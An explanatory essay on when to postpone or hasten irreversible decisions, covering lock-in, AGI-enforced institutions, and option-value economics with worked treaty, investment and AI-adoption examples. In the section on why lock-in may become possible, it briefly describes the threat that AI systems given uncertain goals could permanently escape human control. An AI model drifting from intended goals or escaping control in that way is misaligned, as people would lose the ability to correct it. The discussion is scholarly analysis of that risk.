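# The timing of irreversible decisions: when to postpone lock-in and when to bring it forward

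## What makes a decision irreversible, and what it means to choose its timing

An irreversible decision is one that nobody can undo, or that would take so much money or effort to undo that nobody will. Driving a species to extinction is an example. Whoever faces such a decision has to settle when to make it as well as what to choose, and answering one question doesn't always answer the other. It can make sense to postpone a good decision if its makers will soon know more, or to make a mediocre one now if the chance is about to disappear. Economists and environmental lawyers have worked on this problem for decades. Philosophers and AI researchers have taken it up more recently, because some of them think that people alive now may gain the power to permanently determine parts of the future.

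The unopened tomb of Qin Shi Huang, China's first emperor, is a plain case of postponing an irreversible step. Farmers digging a well near Xi'an found his terracotta army in 1974. Archaeologists have since excavated workshops, chariot pits and the soldiers, but never the central mound. VnExpress' *Why the tomb of China's first emperor Qin Shi Huang remains unopened* gives the main reason, which is that the soldiers' bright paint faded within minutes of exposure to air. Some officials want the chamber opened to attract tourists, according to The World of Chinese, while Yuan Zhongyi, a former museum director, would leave it shut, partly because the means of preserving its contents may not exist yet. Zhang Bai, then deputy director of China's heritage administration, made a similar point in 2005, citing excavated elephant tusks that crumbled to powder in two hours, according to ETV Bharat's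 Telugu-language report *చైనా చెప్పని చక్రవర్తి సమాధి రహస్యాలు* (2026).

The case for waiting rests on a forecast that conservation will improve, and so far it has. Live Science describes a technique, unknown to the excavators of the 1970s, that keeps the paint on the soldiers as they come out of the ground. Waiting also has few drawbacks here, unlike in most decisions that people argue about, because the relics have been stable for over 2,000 years and no rival is racing to open the mound first.

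### Irreversibility as a matter of degree

In the literal sense, every act is irreversible because time runs one way. The legal scholar Sunstein (2008) makes this point in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* with the example of Jones, who plays tennis this afternoon instead of working and cannot get the afternoon back. This definition is too broad to help anyone make a decision about a forest.

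Michael Aird, posting as MichaelA (2023), offers a more useful test in *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, one that treats irreversibility as a matter of degree. Suppose people push something from one state to another, later wish they hadn't, and change their behaviour accordingly. The test is how much of their effect remains. His example is a campaign to make politicians notice an issue, where the campaign looks 60% likely to be a good idea and 20% likely to be a bad one. If it turns out badly, the campaigners can stop, and other priorities may push the issue off the agenda again. Or the politicians might have noticed the issue anyway a few years later, in which case the campaign's own effect shrinks with time. The campaigners could also explain their change of mind to the people they persuaded, though Aird expects this to undo less of the effect than fading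 does.

How irreversible a decision is depends mostly on what it would cost to undo the damage. Sunstein notes that even lost forests can grow back if somebody pays for it. The value of what is lost also matters. Losing a wisdom tooth is permanent, but hardly anyone minds. A minuscule permanent change in global temperature would not justify expensive precautions if it did no harm, but the loss of a large forest full of wildlife might.

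Compensation can't reverse some losses. People who mourn a lost species of tiger, for example, don't regard it as equivalent to a sum of money. Economists also use "irreversible" to describe spending that nobody can recover, such as the cost of an advertising campaign or of improvements to a factory. In that sense, precautions are irreversible too. Cutting greenhouse gas emissions requires investment that can't be recovered, and it may push a country towards nuclear power, which carries lasting risks of its own. The irreversibility of one option therefore doesn't settle when to act, because the alternative may also be irreversible.

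### Lock-in and persistent path-dependence

Irreversibility in the course of a whole society is usually called lock-in. In the social sciences, *path dependence* means that past decisions make some future choices harder than others. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, treats lock-in as the stricter case in which a past choice makes the alternatives unavailable. The philosopher Toby Ord defined it similarly in *The Precipice* (2020), as a state in which key aspects of civilisation's future are almost impossible to change.

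In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) point out that defining lock-in as the impossibility of change requires a list of who has which options, and that this list is hard to draw up for beings designed not to want change. They therefore define lock-in by probability. A feature of the long-run future is locked in at a given time if there is notable uncertainty about it before that time and a much smaller set of outcomes has any real chance afterwards. The probabilities are those of an imaginary observer who has watched millions of civilisations like ours and still treats the weather as random. Human extinction is a lock-in event on this definition, and so is the departure of many independent groups into space in different directions, if it makes global coordination permanently infeasible.

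Their narrower notion is *global value lock-in*. Powerful actors might at first come to adopt many different values, but after lock-in all of them hold values from a much smaller set, and it is very unlikely that any will ever adopt values from outside it. This condition must last at least millions of years, though not necessarily forever. Finnveden and colleagues concede as a drawback that the definition covers both a ruler who rashly fixes his current best guess and a thoughtful society that has reflected for so long that it is unlikely to change its mind, so lock-in in this sense can be good or bad.

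The philosopher William MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), calls this the best definition he knows but still finds the term "lock-in" awkward. It suggests a state that nobody can leave, whereas in the cases that worry him most, the people in power could change course but never do. A locked-in society can also keep changing. If either the United States or China came to dominate the world, its form of government might change many times, yet the long-run future might differ greatly depending on which country it was. He therefore prefers *persistent path-dependence*, meaning effects that could easily not have happened, that last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and that predictably change how good the future is. *Here Are The Pathways*, a post on the threat of AI lock-in, grants that his term may be more precise but keeps the shorter one because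 it is easier to pass on. The shorter term does little harm as long as readers don't take it to mean that change is impossible.

### Why permanent lock-in may become possible

Rulers have often wanted to lock in the future, but they died, their heirs wanted other things, their officials drifted from the original aims, and new inventions or foreign armies disrupted their plans. MacAskill argues that technology could remove these obstacles within the lifetimes of people alive today. Most of his argument assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

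The most developed proposal is for institutions that AI enforces. A dominant government would train an AGI to understand a constitution and aim to enforce it. The government would then design all military and police machines to obey that constitution, and store copies of the AGI in many places so that no single disaster could destroy it. From time to time, the government would reload the original AGI to check whether its successors had strayed. MacAskill compares this check to conjuring up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton instead of asking the Supreme Court what they meant. Two countries could bind themselves to a treaty in the same way if each could verify how the other's machines worked.

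Finnveden and colleagues are fairly confident that a dominant institution could be defended and that its values could be stored, since digital error correction can preserve information almost indefinitely. They are less sure that AI systems would keep the intended goals while learning new things. The whole scheme also depends on giving an AI those goals in the first place, which they say nobody yet knows how to do. In their view, failure could lead to another kind of lock-in, because people who kept building more capable AI without solving this problem might lose control for good.

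Longer lifespans would also help a regime last. If Stalin could have uploaded and copied his mind, every member of the Politburo could have been a copy of him. The evidence on how much death matters is mixed. The economist Bryan Caplan holds that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg, cited by Finnveden and colleagues, found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged, which suggests that most dictators lose power for reasons other than old age.

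Designed minds might therefore matter more. If most future beings are AI systems, somebody will choose their preferences, and a regime whose subjects sincerely endorse it will not face a rebellion. This could happen without a tyrant, if a well-meaning generation gave its successors the moral views of the day and so ended the turnover through which those views used to improve. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Google DeepMind researchers Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) describe a related risk, which they found in a mathematical model of how social norms evolve when people use AI often. They warn that alignment methods that do not adapt as norms change may lock values in.

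The remaining mechanisms concern outsiders. Foreign armies ended Nazi rule in Germany after twelve years, but a world government would have no foreign armies to fear. MacAskill thinks that an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, could turn one country's small lead into that kind of dominance. Even without a single dominant power, settling space could have a similar effect. If star systems are much easier to defend than to conquer, whoever gets them first can keep them, so their first allocation, by auction or by "finders keepers", may be more or less permanent. We can only guess whether star systems would be that easy to defend. Control of rocket launches could matter sooner. In a 2026 Forethought discussion, the researchers Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson asked whether the United States, which might soon hold around 99% of the world's launch capacity, could lock its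 rivals out of space.

### The objection that effects wash out

Sceptics reply that people have tried this before. The pharaoh Akhenaten suppressed the worship of every god but Aten and gave his monuments names meaning that they would stand for ever. After his death, the old religion returned and many of the monuments were torn down.

In *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*, the philosopher Schwitzgebel argues against the idea that effects a billion years away should influence present choices. An act today can make a difference then only if an unbroken chain of causes connects the two. If the chain has even odds of surviving each century, its chance of lasting a billion years is below one in 10<sup>1,000,000</sup>. Even if humanity reaches safety and locks in good values, with only a 1% risk of losing them in each million years, the chance that they last the full billion is about 0.004%.

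MacAskill replies that past upheaval is poor evidence of endless upheaval if its causes are about to disappear. He thinks they are, since rulers need not die and inventions will run out once a civilisation has discovered nearly everything. He compares this to a roulette wheel, where the ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins and then settles in a slot. Finnveden and colleagues add that if a society has some fixed chance each year of falling into a stable state, it will end up in one given enough years.

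The main question is whether the risk that a lock-in breaks stays roughly constant or falls towards zero. In Schwitzgebel's calculation, cutting that risk from 1% to 0.001% per million years raises the chance of lasting a billion years from 0.004% to about 99%. He doubts that anyone could make the risk so low, because a government rigid enough to last might be too rigid to survive a threat it had not foreseen, and creative descendants are unlikely to stay bound by their ancestors' values. Designing minds to keep those values would answer the second doubt, if it works. The first is harder to answer, because the surest way to prevent drift is to stop learning. Finnveden and colleagues accept that a civilisation that halted its technology too early might not leave Earth before the planet became uninhabitable.

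Akhenaten had none of these tools, so we can learn little about them from his failure, and nobody has tested them since. When choosing the date of a decision, though, we can treat it as irreversible even if it lasts much less than a billion years. An arrangement that binds people for five centuries is irreversible for everyone who has to live under it, and Schwitzgebel himself supports planning on that scale.

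### Three dates in one decision

The date of an irreversible decision can mean three things: when the option becomes available, when somebody takes it, or when it becomes binding. At the emperor's tomb, the option of opening the chamber without ruining it becomes available when conservators have the technique. The state takes the option when it orders the dig. The decision becomes binding when air reaches the chamber, and until then an official can still stop the dig.

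With an AI-enforced constitution, the dates could lie decades or centuries apart. Finnveden and colleagues do not claim that highly stable institutions would be feasible as soon as AGI exists, since the stabilising technology may take longer. Someone would then have to use that technology, and MacAskill argues separately that someone would, citing the long record of rulers who purged their opponents when they could. Lock-in might then happen gradually. A dominant group could secure its power for a few decades, use those decades to secure a few centuries, and decide only along the way which values to preserve. There might be no identifiable day on which lock-in occurred. It might also happen before anyone noticed, if a government reached what MacAskill calls lock-in escape velocity, the point at which each period of entrenched power is enough to secure a longer one.

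Measures that change the timing of a decision can affect different dates. Slower research postpones when an option becomes available. A moratorium, an agreed or imposed suspension of some activity, postpones the use of an existing option. An expiry date in a treaty lets the parties act now but postpones lock-in. People who seem to disagree about timing may have different dates in mind. For example, someone who wants nothing binding for fifty years may want to sign a provisional agreement as soon as possible.

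### The two pulls

According to MichaelA, delay can be better than acting now only if decision-makers expect to be better informed later or expect the act itself to become more beneficial. When they expect to learn more, keeping the choice open has its own value, which economists call option value.

People have reason to commit early because, while they wait, they forgo benefits, harms continue, and they may miss the one occasion when a government would have listened. Someone else may also settle the matter first, and worse. Finnveden and colleagues think some stability may be necessary just to prevent bad values from being locked in later. MacAskill observes that a liberal society that leaves everything open accepts some risk of a fascist takeover one day. He adds that a fascist regime has the same reason to commit early, since it could fall to liberal democracy.

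## The value of waiting for information

Economists worked out the case for waiting in two papers published in 1974. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, began with the economist Allen Kneese's complaint that studies of pollution damage treated a matter of chance as certain. They then asked how uncertainty should affect a decision to develop wild land that nobody can restore. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, examined plans for a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests.

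Both papers reached much the same result. A planner who replaces each uncertain quantity with its average will make irreversible choices more often than he should. This holds even for a risk-neutral planner, who doesn't care whether he gets a sure 50 or an even chance of 100 or nothing, so the case for waiting doesn't depend on risk aversion. Waiting is valuable because the planner can use what he learns in the meantime, which he can't do if he has already cleared the forest.

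### The two-period model

*Quasi-option value*, a chapter of the OECD's manual on cost-benefit analysis, presents a simplified version of Arrow and Fisher's model. A government can keep a forest or convert it to farmland, and there are two periods, now and later. If the government converts the forest now, it earns a known amount in each period, D<sub>0</sub> and then D<sub>1</sub>. If it keeps the forest, it gets V<sub>0</sub> now but doesn't yet know what the forest will be worth later. That value will be V<sub>high</sub> with probability p, perhaps because the plants turn out to hold valuable genetic information, and V<sub>low</sub> otherwise.

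Between the two periods the government finds out which value is the true one. It can then still convert a forest that it has kept, but it can't bring back a forest that it has cleared. Suppose also that farming is worth more than a low-value forest and less than a high-value one. The government has three plans to choose from, with these expected values:

- Convert now: D<sub>0</sub> + D<sub>1</sub>
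- Keep the forest for good: V<sub>0</sub> + p × V<sub>high</sub> + (1 − p) × V<sub>low</sub>
- Keep it for now and decide later: V<sub>0</sub> + p × V<sub>high</sub> + (1 − p) × D<sub>1</sub>

In an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the government compares converting the forest now with keeping it for good, even though a forest kept this year can still be converted next year. Deciding later is better than keeping it for good by (1 − p) × (D<sub>1</sub> − V<sub>low</sub>), which is the chance that the forest proves to be of little value, multiplied by what the government would then gain by converting it. An ordinary analysis leaves this amount out, so it undervalues preservation, and a government that relies on it will clear some forests it should have kept for at least one more period.

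The mistake can only make waiting look less valuable than it is. A government can use news about the forest only while the forest is still standing. After clearing it, the government would get D<sub>1</sub> whatever it learned, so there is no similar amount to add to the value of converting now.

The chance to learn raises the standard that the irreversible option has to meet, but waiting can still be the wrong choice. If farming would earn a great deal this year and the standing forest earns little, the government may do better to convert at once, even after counting the value of what it could learn by waiting.

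### A worked example

Suppose that several parties are considering a permanent arrangement, such as a treaty without an exit clause. It has a 60% chance of turning out well, in which case it will be worth 100, and a 40% chance of turning out badly, in which case it will be worth −50. Staying without a treaty is worth 0. If the parties commit now, the expected value is:

0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × (−50) = 60 − 20 = 40

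If they had to choose now or never, they should sign, because 40 is more than 0.

Now suppose that in a year they will know for certain whether the arrangement is a good one, and that a year's delay costs 10% of its value. If it is good, they will sign. If it is bad, they will walk away with 0. Before the cost of delay, this plan is worth:

0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 0 = 60

After the 10% loss from delay, waiting is worth 0.9 × 60 = 54, which is 14 more than committing now. Waiting avoids an expected loss of 20 from signing a bad treaty, but the delay loses 10% of 60, which is 6. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980) gives the general rule for investors, which is to go ahead only when delay would cost more than the expected value of the information gained by waiting. The same rule favors waiting here, because the information is worth 20 and the delay loses 6.

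In this example, a larger payoff weakens the case for waiting. If the good outcome were worth 400 instead of 100, waiting a year would still avoid an expected loss of only 20, but it would reduce the expected gain by 24. The parties should then sign at once, because signing now has an expected value of 220, compared with 216 for waiting.

Information is rarely certain, though. Suppose that after a year the parties will have an expert report that is right 80% of the time, whether the arrangement is good or bad. There are four possible cases:

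| | Favourable report | Unfavourable report |
|---|---|---|
| Arrangement is good (60%) | 48% | 12% |
| Arrangement is bad (40%) | 8% | 32% |

After an unfavourable report they should refuse, because the 12% of cases in which the arrangement is good contribute 12 to the expected value of signing and the 32% in which it is bad take away 16. After a favourable report they should sign. Their plan is then worth:

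0.48 × 100 + 0.08 × (−50) = 48 − 4 = 44

The year's delay reduces the value of waiting to 0.9 × 44 = 39.6, so committing now is slightly better. Even after waiting, the parties would sign a bad treaty 8% of the time and refuse a good one 12% of the time. If the report were right 81% of the time, waiting would be slightly better. Nobody knows the chances of a real treaty this precisely, so the parties should treat such a result as a tie.

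Suppose the parties could leave a bad treaty for free, and the 10% they lose by waiting is the first year's share of the treaty's value. Signing at once would then beat waiting. They would get an expected 4 in the first year and, by staying only if the treaty proved good, an expected 54 after that, for a total of 58. The advantage disappears if they would lose more than 10, in today's value, by leaving. If they would lose more than 45, they will stay even in a bad treaty, because only 45 of the loss from it remains after the first year.

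If the exit cost is between those two figures, the parties would pay to leave a treaty that turned out badly, but they should still wait before signing. At an exit cost of 30, for example, signing now is worth 46 and waiting is worth 54. The argument for waiting therefore also applies to many decisions that people could reverse at a cost.

### Quasi-option value and option value

Economists use "option value" for several different quantities, and confusing them can lead to the wrong decision. *What's the Option?* (Traeger 2013) separates the two that matter most here.

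*Quasi-option value*, a term from Arrow and Fisher's work, is what learning adds once someone has decided to postpone. It is the difference in value between postponing with learning and postponing without it. If the parties waited a year and learned nothing, they would sign anyway, and the arrangement would be worth 0.9 × 40 = 36. If waiting gave them certain knowledge, it would be worth 54, so the quasi-option value is 18.

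The economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck define *option value* as the gain from being able to wait and learn, compared with the best now-or-never choice. In the example, that choice is to sign, which is worth 40. Being able to wait raises the value to 54, so the option value is 54 − 40 = 14.

| | Certain knowledge | Report right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Commit now | 40 | 40 |
| Wait, learning nothing | 36 | 36 |
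| Wait and learn | 54 | 39.6 |
| Quasi-option value | 18 | 3.6 |
| Option value | 14 | 0 |

The two quantities can differ, as they do with the 80% report. Its quasi-option value is positive because a party that had to wait would rather have the report than not, but the option value is zero because the parties do better by not waiting at all. A positive quasi-option value is therefore not a reason to delay by itself, and anyone told that a delay has "positive option value" needs to know which quantity the speaker means.

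Traeger shows how to reach the right decision with either measure. If Dixit and Pindyck's option value is positive, the parties should wait. If it is zero, the ordinary rule applies, and they should go ahead when the expected net benefit is positive. Quasi-option value must first be added to the value of postponing without learning, which Traeger calls the *simple option value*. In the example this is 36, since the parties could still sign next year on today's evidence. They should commit now only if the 40 they would get exceeds the sum of the two values. That sum is 18 + 36 = 54 with certain knowledge, so they should wait, and 3.6 + 36 = 39.6 with the report, so they should commit. Traeger recommends Dixit and Pindyck's version as a plain decision rule, and quasi-option value for showing how much of the benefit of waiting comes from learning.

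Hanemann (1989) points out in *Information and the concept of option value* that quasi-option value also differs from the value of the information in the decision as a whole. Learning that the 80% report was on its way wouldn't help the parties in the example, since their best plan would still be to sign today.

An older meaning of "option value" concerns attitudes to risk. People may pay to keep a park open although they will probably never visit it, much as they pay for insurance. The OECD notes that option value in this sense depends on risk aversion and can even be negative. This kind of option value doesn't require anyone to learn anything, so it has no direct bearing on when to make a decision.

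The OECD says analysts should not list quasi-option value among the benefits of a forest, next to timber and tourism, as they sometimes do. Quasi-option value is a gain from a better way of deciding, so a planner who has compared all the plans, including the plan to wait, has already counted it.

### When the uncertainty never ends

As in the examples so far, the firm in the simplest case in Dixit and Pindyck's *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994) can wait for one piece of news. *Option value*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, sets out the case. The firm can spend $1,600 on a factory that makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $200 today. Next year the price will rise to $300 or fall to $100, with equal odds, and stay there. At 10% interest, the expected sales are worth $2,200, so the expected gain from building now is $600. If the firm waits a year and builds only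 if the price rises, the expected gain is $773. The ability to wait is therefore worth $173, even though the firm gives up a year's sales.

Most uncertainty doesn't end after a year. The price of copper will be uncertain next year too, and the year after. A mining company that waited until it knew everything would never open a mine. It needs to know how good the project must look before it should stop waiting, and Dixit and Pindyck's threshold answers this:

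V* = β / (β − 1) × I

Here I is the cost of the project, which nobody can recover after paying it. V is what the finished project would be worth today, and it moves up and down at random. V* is the value that V must reach before the investor should commit. The number β is the positive solution of this equation:

½σ²β(β − 1) + (r − δ)β − r = 0

In this equation, r is the interest rate on safe investments. The payout rate, δ, is the income the finished project would yield each year as a share of its value. The investor goes without this income while waiting. The volatility, σ, is the standard deviation of the percentage changes in the project's value over a year. At a volatility of 20%, a rise or fall of about a fifth within a year would not be unusual.

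β also measures the percentage by which the option to invest gains value, approximately, when V rises by 1%. At the threshold V*, investing and waiting must be equally good, so the option is worth V* − I. A small rise in V must also add the same amount to the value of each, because otherwise the investor could do better by moving the threshold. A rise of 1 in V adds 1 to the value of investing and β × (V* − I) / V* to the value of the option. Setting these equal gives the formula for V*.

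In Dixit and Pindyck's standard case, the interest rate and the payout rate are both 4% and the volatility is 20%. The middle term of the equation is then zero, and σ² is 0.04, which leaves:

0.02 × β(β − 1) = 0.04

So β(β − 1) = 2 and β = 2. The threshold is 2 / (2 − 1) = 2 times the cost. If the project costs 100, an investor should wait until it is worth 200.

This means turning down projects that look clearly profitable. Suppose a project costs 100 and is worth 150. Investing now gains 50. Waiting until it is worth 200 would gain 100, but that might take many years or never happen. Under the formula, which allows for both risks, the option to wait is worth (150 / 200)² × 100 = 56.25. Investing today gives up that option for a gain of only 50.

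The threshold depends heavily on volatility and the payout rate. If volatility is 10%, the project needs to be worth only about 1.4 times its cost, and if it is 40%, about 3.7 times. Doubling the payout rate to 8% while volatility stays at 20% also lowers the threshold to about 1.4, because the investor gives up more income by waiting. If the payout rate is zero, the investor loses nothing by waiting and should never commit, and anyone who argues for waiting without counting what is lost is implicitly assuming this case.

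McDonald and Siegel had already found much the same thing in *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1982), using a model in which the project's cost also fluctuates. In their simulations, it could be best to wait until benefits were twice the cost, under assumptions they called "surprisingly reasonable".

For treaties and constitutions, as for investments, an irreversible step should have to meet a higher threshold when there is more left to learn and a lower one when delay does more harm. But the factor of two should not be carried over to them. The formula assumes that the investor can observe the project's market value from day to day and estimate its volatility, which nobody can do for a constitution. It also assumes that the option never expires and that no rival takes the project while the investor waits.

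### How much it matters in practice

The best evidence that people value waiting comes from business. *Testing the Option Value Theory of Irreversible Investment* compares the theory with Canadian copper mines' decisions to invest in capacity, and finds that it satisfactorily explains the size and timing of the investments. But mining is an easy case, because copper has a public price and the mine's owners bear the loss if they invest too soon. A legislature deciding about a forest has no such price to watch, and its members may be out of office when the loss appears.

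According to the OECD, there is less evidence on environmental decisions. It describes a 2002 study of Costa Rican forests by Bulte and colleagues, which found that uncertainty about the forests' value justified more conservation than certainty would have. This effect was considerably less important than ordinary questions of valuation, such as how much the forests are worth to the rest of the world and how fast that value is rising. A planner with a poor estimate of a forest's value may gain more by improving that estimate than by adding a careful calculation of quasi-option value.

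Surveys suggest that the public values waiting for information. Corrigan and colleagues (2008) studied what people would pay for cleaner water at Clear Lake in Iowa, and how much compensation they would require for committing now instead of waiting a year to learn more. The compensation was more than 75% of the average amount they would pay for the improvement. This is a large share, but it comes from 158 people answering questions about a hypothetical purchase.

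The theory does not cover every kind of choice. In *Environment, Uncertainty, and Option Values*, Mäler and Fisher say that the results rest on fairly strong assumptions, including some about the shape of the benefits, but they think these are often plausible as a first approximation. They apply the theory to part of a national park in central Thailand that the government could develop. In the basic model, a planner must develop all of the land or none of it, and Hanemann finds that some of his conclusions need changing when the planner can develop any fraction.

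### What has to be true for waiting to pay

Waiting helps only if information arrives, but it can be the better choice even when arrival is unlikely. In the treaty example, if the parties will sign on today's evidence should no conclusive answer arrive within the year, waiting beats signing now when the chance of an answer is more than about 22%. How soon the answer arrives matters more than how likely it is. Waiting three years for an answer that is sure to come is worth 43.7, which is still more than the 40 from signing now, but waiting four years is worth only 39.4.

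For waiting to be useful, the information must also come with the passage of time. *Quasi-Option Value: Some Misconceptions Dispelled* calls this "independent learning", because in Arrow and Fisher's model news about the forest arrives whether or not anyone develops the land. If people can learn only by acting, as with a new drug that someone has to try, they may learn nothing by waiting.

The information also has to be able to change the decision. Suppose the report on the treaty were right only 70% of the time. The treaty would still have a positive expected value after an unfavourable report, so the parties would sign either way and gain nothing by waiting a year. In this example, the same is true of any report that is right less than 75% of the time. Strong prior confidence can also make waiting a mistake. If the treaty had more than a five-in-six chance of being good, the parties should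 sign today even if they could know for certain in a year, because the small chance of avoiding a bad treaty wouldn't make up for the delay.

People who call for more research before a decision often show that much is unknown, which is nearly always true, without saying which finding would change their choice. It would help if they wrote down in advance which results would make them go ahead and which would make them refuse. If they can't think of a result that would make them refuse, they are waiting for some reason other than information.

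The decision-makers also have to act on what they learn. They may instead ignore bad news and sign anyway, or never return to the question, even when the news is good. In the example, the first failure does less to weaken the case for waiting. Even with a 75% chance that the parties would sign regardless of the answer, waiting would be worth 40.5, slightly more than signing now. But a 26% chance that they would never return to the treaty is enough to make signing today the better choice. This comparison depends on the numbers, and ignoring bad news would be far more dangerous if the treaty's bad outcome were much worse. Still, a supporter of a good proposal has a reason to fear an open-ended delay even when the case for more study is sound.

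To be worthwhile, waiting also has to keep the choice open. The OECD notes that warming continues while a country postpones cuts to greenhouse gas emissions, so the country may lose the chance to prevent some of the damage. Some people argue for postponing the cuts until climate science improves, because money spent on them cannot be recovered. A country would have to weigh both losses rather than treat delay as neutral.

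Finally, the information has to come before the option expires. The worked example includes a 10% cost of delay but assumes that the treaty will still be available in a year. If there is a 26% chance that it won't be, perhaps because a government changes or a rival acts first, waiting for certain knowledge is worth slightly less than 40, so the parties should sign now.

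## When the prospect of learning favours acting early

In the two-period model, keeping the forest leaves both options open and clearing it leaves only one, so the chance to learn always counts in favour of keeping it. Many decisions have no option that keeps all the others open. A country that postpones cuts to greenhouse gas emissions adds carbon dioxide that will stay in the atmosphere for roughly 120 years, but one that cuts quickly may close power stations it later wishes it had kept. In cases like this, expecting to learn more can be a reason to act sooner.

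### Two irreversible options

The economist Charles Kolstad (1996) modelled the loss from cutting emissions too quickly. A country that invests in pollution control and then learns that the damage is low can't get rid of the equipment at once, so Kolstad assumed that a country must control at least as much of its emissions next period as it does today. According to *Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000), this assumption is enough to make precautionary cuts a mistake in his model, and the country does better to hold back until it knows more.

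Ulph and Ulph (1997) found that in a textbook model of global warming, the irreversibility of emissions can be a reason to emit more while scientists are still learning, rather than less, as one would expect.

The forest model can't produce this result because clearing the forest affects the future only by removing an option. Emissions also add to a stock of gas that harms people directly, whatever they later decide. Better information changes how people will respond to that harm, and therefore how much an extra tonne emitted today matters to them.

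The irreversibility of emissions also matters only if people might later want to reverse them. If the worst plausible news would lead a country to cut its emissions, but not below zero, it loses nothing by being unable to remove carbon from the air. Gollier and colleagues thought it rather unlikely that anyone would want negative emissions. A country that expects to need carbon removal should give the irreversibility more weight than they did.

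These models show that the prospect of learning can favour either earlier or later action, but not which it favours for the real climate. The effect may also be small. In several numerical climate models of the 1990s, including one by the economist William Nordhaus, learning made little or no difference to the best policy. Gollier and colleagues suspect that the modellers got this result because they left out irreversibility and assumed an attitude to risk for which learning has no effect.

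### When better information makes people more cautious

The economist Larry Epstein (1980) worked out a general condition for whether expecting to learn more should make people more careful today. Suppose people consume a product that may be toxic. Consuming one more unit now reduces their future welfare by 0 if they are sure the product is safe and by 10 if they are sure it is toxic. If the odds are even and they will soon learn the truth, the expected loss is 5.

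If they will learn nothing, they will still believe that the odds are even when they make their next choice. The loss from consuming today might then be 3, so the prospect of news increases the loss and they should consume less. Or it might be 7, so the prospect of news reduces the loss and they should consume more. In Epstein's terms, better information always reduces consumption today if the effect of today's consumption on future welfare is a concave function of people's beliefs, and always increases it if that function is convex.

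This is correct but hard to use, because the function's shape isn't easy to determine. Gollier and colleagues found a condition that depends on *risk aversion*, which is how much people dislike a gamble, and *prudence*, which is how much more they save when their future income becomes less certain.

In their model, people consume a good in two periods and suffer the damage in the second. The damage depends on their total consumption, less whatever has decayed in between. Better science improves their later choices, which makes them better off in the future and gives them less reason to hold back now. But it also makes their future consumption more variable, because they will react strongly to good or bad news, and prudent people prepare for that by consuming less now. The second effect is larger only if prudence is more than twice risk aversion.

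This condition is demanding. If a person's relative risk aversion is a constant γ, her absolute risk aversion at consumption x is γ/x and her prudence is (γ + 1)/x. Prudence is more than twice risk aversion only if γ + 1 > 2γ, which means γ < 1. Someone with a γ of exactly 1 would be indifferent between taking and refusing a bet with even chances of permanently doubling or halving her consumption. Anyone who would refuse that bet fails the condition, and that probably includes most people. Published estimates of γ range from 0.1 to 100.

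A numerical example in the paper shows roughly how large the effect can be. Each unit consumed does damage worth either 1.15 or 0.8 units, with even odds, and the most informative news available shifts those odds to 70–30. When γ is 0.5, the prospect of this news cuts today's consumption from 10 to 4. Consumption falls below 2 if people also can't remove the pollutant faster than it decays. When γ is 2, the prospect of more informative news raises consumption if there is no such limit, but with the limit, consumption falls at some levels of information and rises at others.

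This matters for the precautionary principle, which appears in many environmental treaties. The Rio Declaration of 1992 states that when serious or irreversible damage is threatened, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Gollier and colleagues take this to mean that the prospect of better science should not weaken prevention today. On that reading, a general dislike of risk doesn't justify the principle, and for many ordinary preferences it favours less prevention now. Irreversible damage does support the principle, and when prudence is high enough, attitudes to risk strengthen that support.

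Even where the condition holds, they can prove the result only for certain families of preferences, or for risks that are small or have just two possible outcomes. A government that relies on the principle therefore needs to describe the particular risk. In *Precautionary principle*, Gollier and Treich mention people's dislike of not knowing the odds as another possible basis for the principle. They also warn that interest groups can exploit a lack of evidence and that governments can use the principle as cover for protectionism.

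### Pilots as a third choice

In all these models, news arrives whatever people do. But some knowledge comes only from trying something. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) therefore adds a limited pilot as a third option besides acting and waiting. Its example is a firm deciding when to adopt AI. In each period, the firm earns its skill at using AI multiplied by the quality of the AI available. Its skill is 0.8 and today's AI has a quality of 1. Full deployment costs 2, which the firm can't recover. AI will be better next period, but nobody knows by how much.

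- **Deploy now.** The firm pays 2, earns 0.8 at once and raises its skill to 1. Because it has built its system around today's AI, it captures only a share of the later improvement.
- **Wait.** The firm pays nothing now. It deploys next period only if AI has reached a quality of 2.5, since 0.8 × 2.5 just covers the cost.
- **Run a pilot.** The firm pays 0.12 and earns nothing now, but its skill rises to 1.2. Deploying next period then pays once AI reaches about 1.67.

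Tewari works out what each choice is worth under different assumptions:

| Expected quality of AI next period | Share of improvement captured | Deploy now | Pilot | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 80% | 0.054 | −0.103 | 0.000 |
| 1.8 | 20% | −0.098 | 0.117 | 0.014 |
| 1.8 | 80% | 0.358 | 0.117 | 0.014 |
| 2.4 | 20% | 0.016 | 0.726 | 0.160 |
| 2.4 | 90% | 0.947 | 0.726 | 0.160 |

When the expected quality is 1.8, the pilot is better than waiting as long as it costs less than about 0.22. When the expected quality is only 1.4, the firm will rarely want to deploy next period even with more skill, so a pilot at the same price loses money.

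Faster progress can be a reason to commit later. At an expected quality of 1.8, deploying now is better than running the pilot if the firm's system can capture at least 48% of the improvement. At 2.4, it needs to capture at least 73%, because the firm has more to lose by tying itself to today's AI. Greater uncertainty about future AI can also favour delay, because it raises the value of waiting and of running a pilot, but not of deploying now. A firm that waits or runs a pilot can still decline to deploy if AI improves less than hoped.

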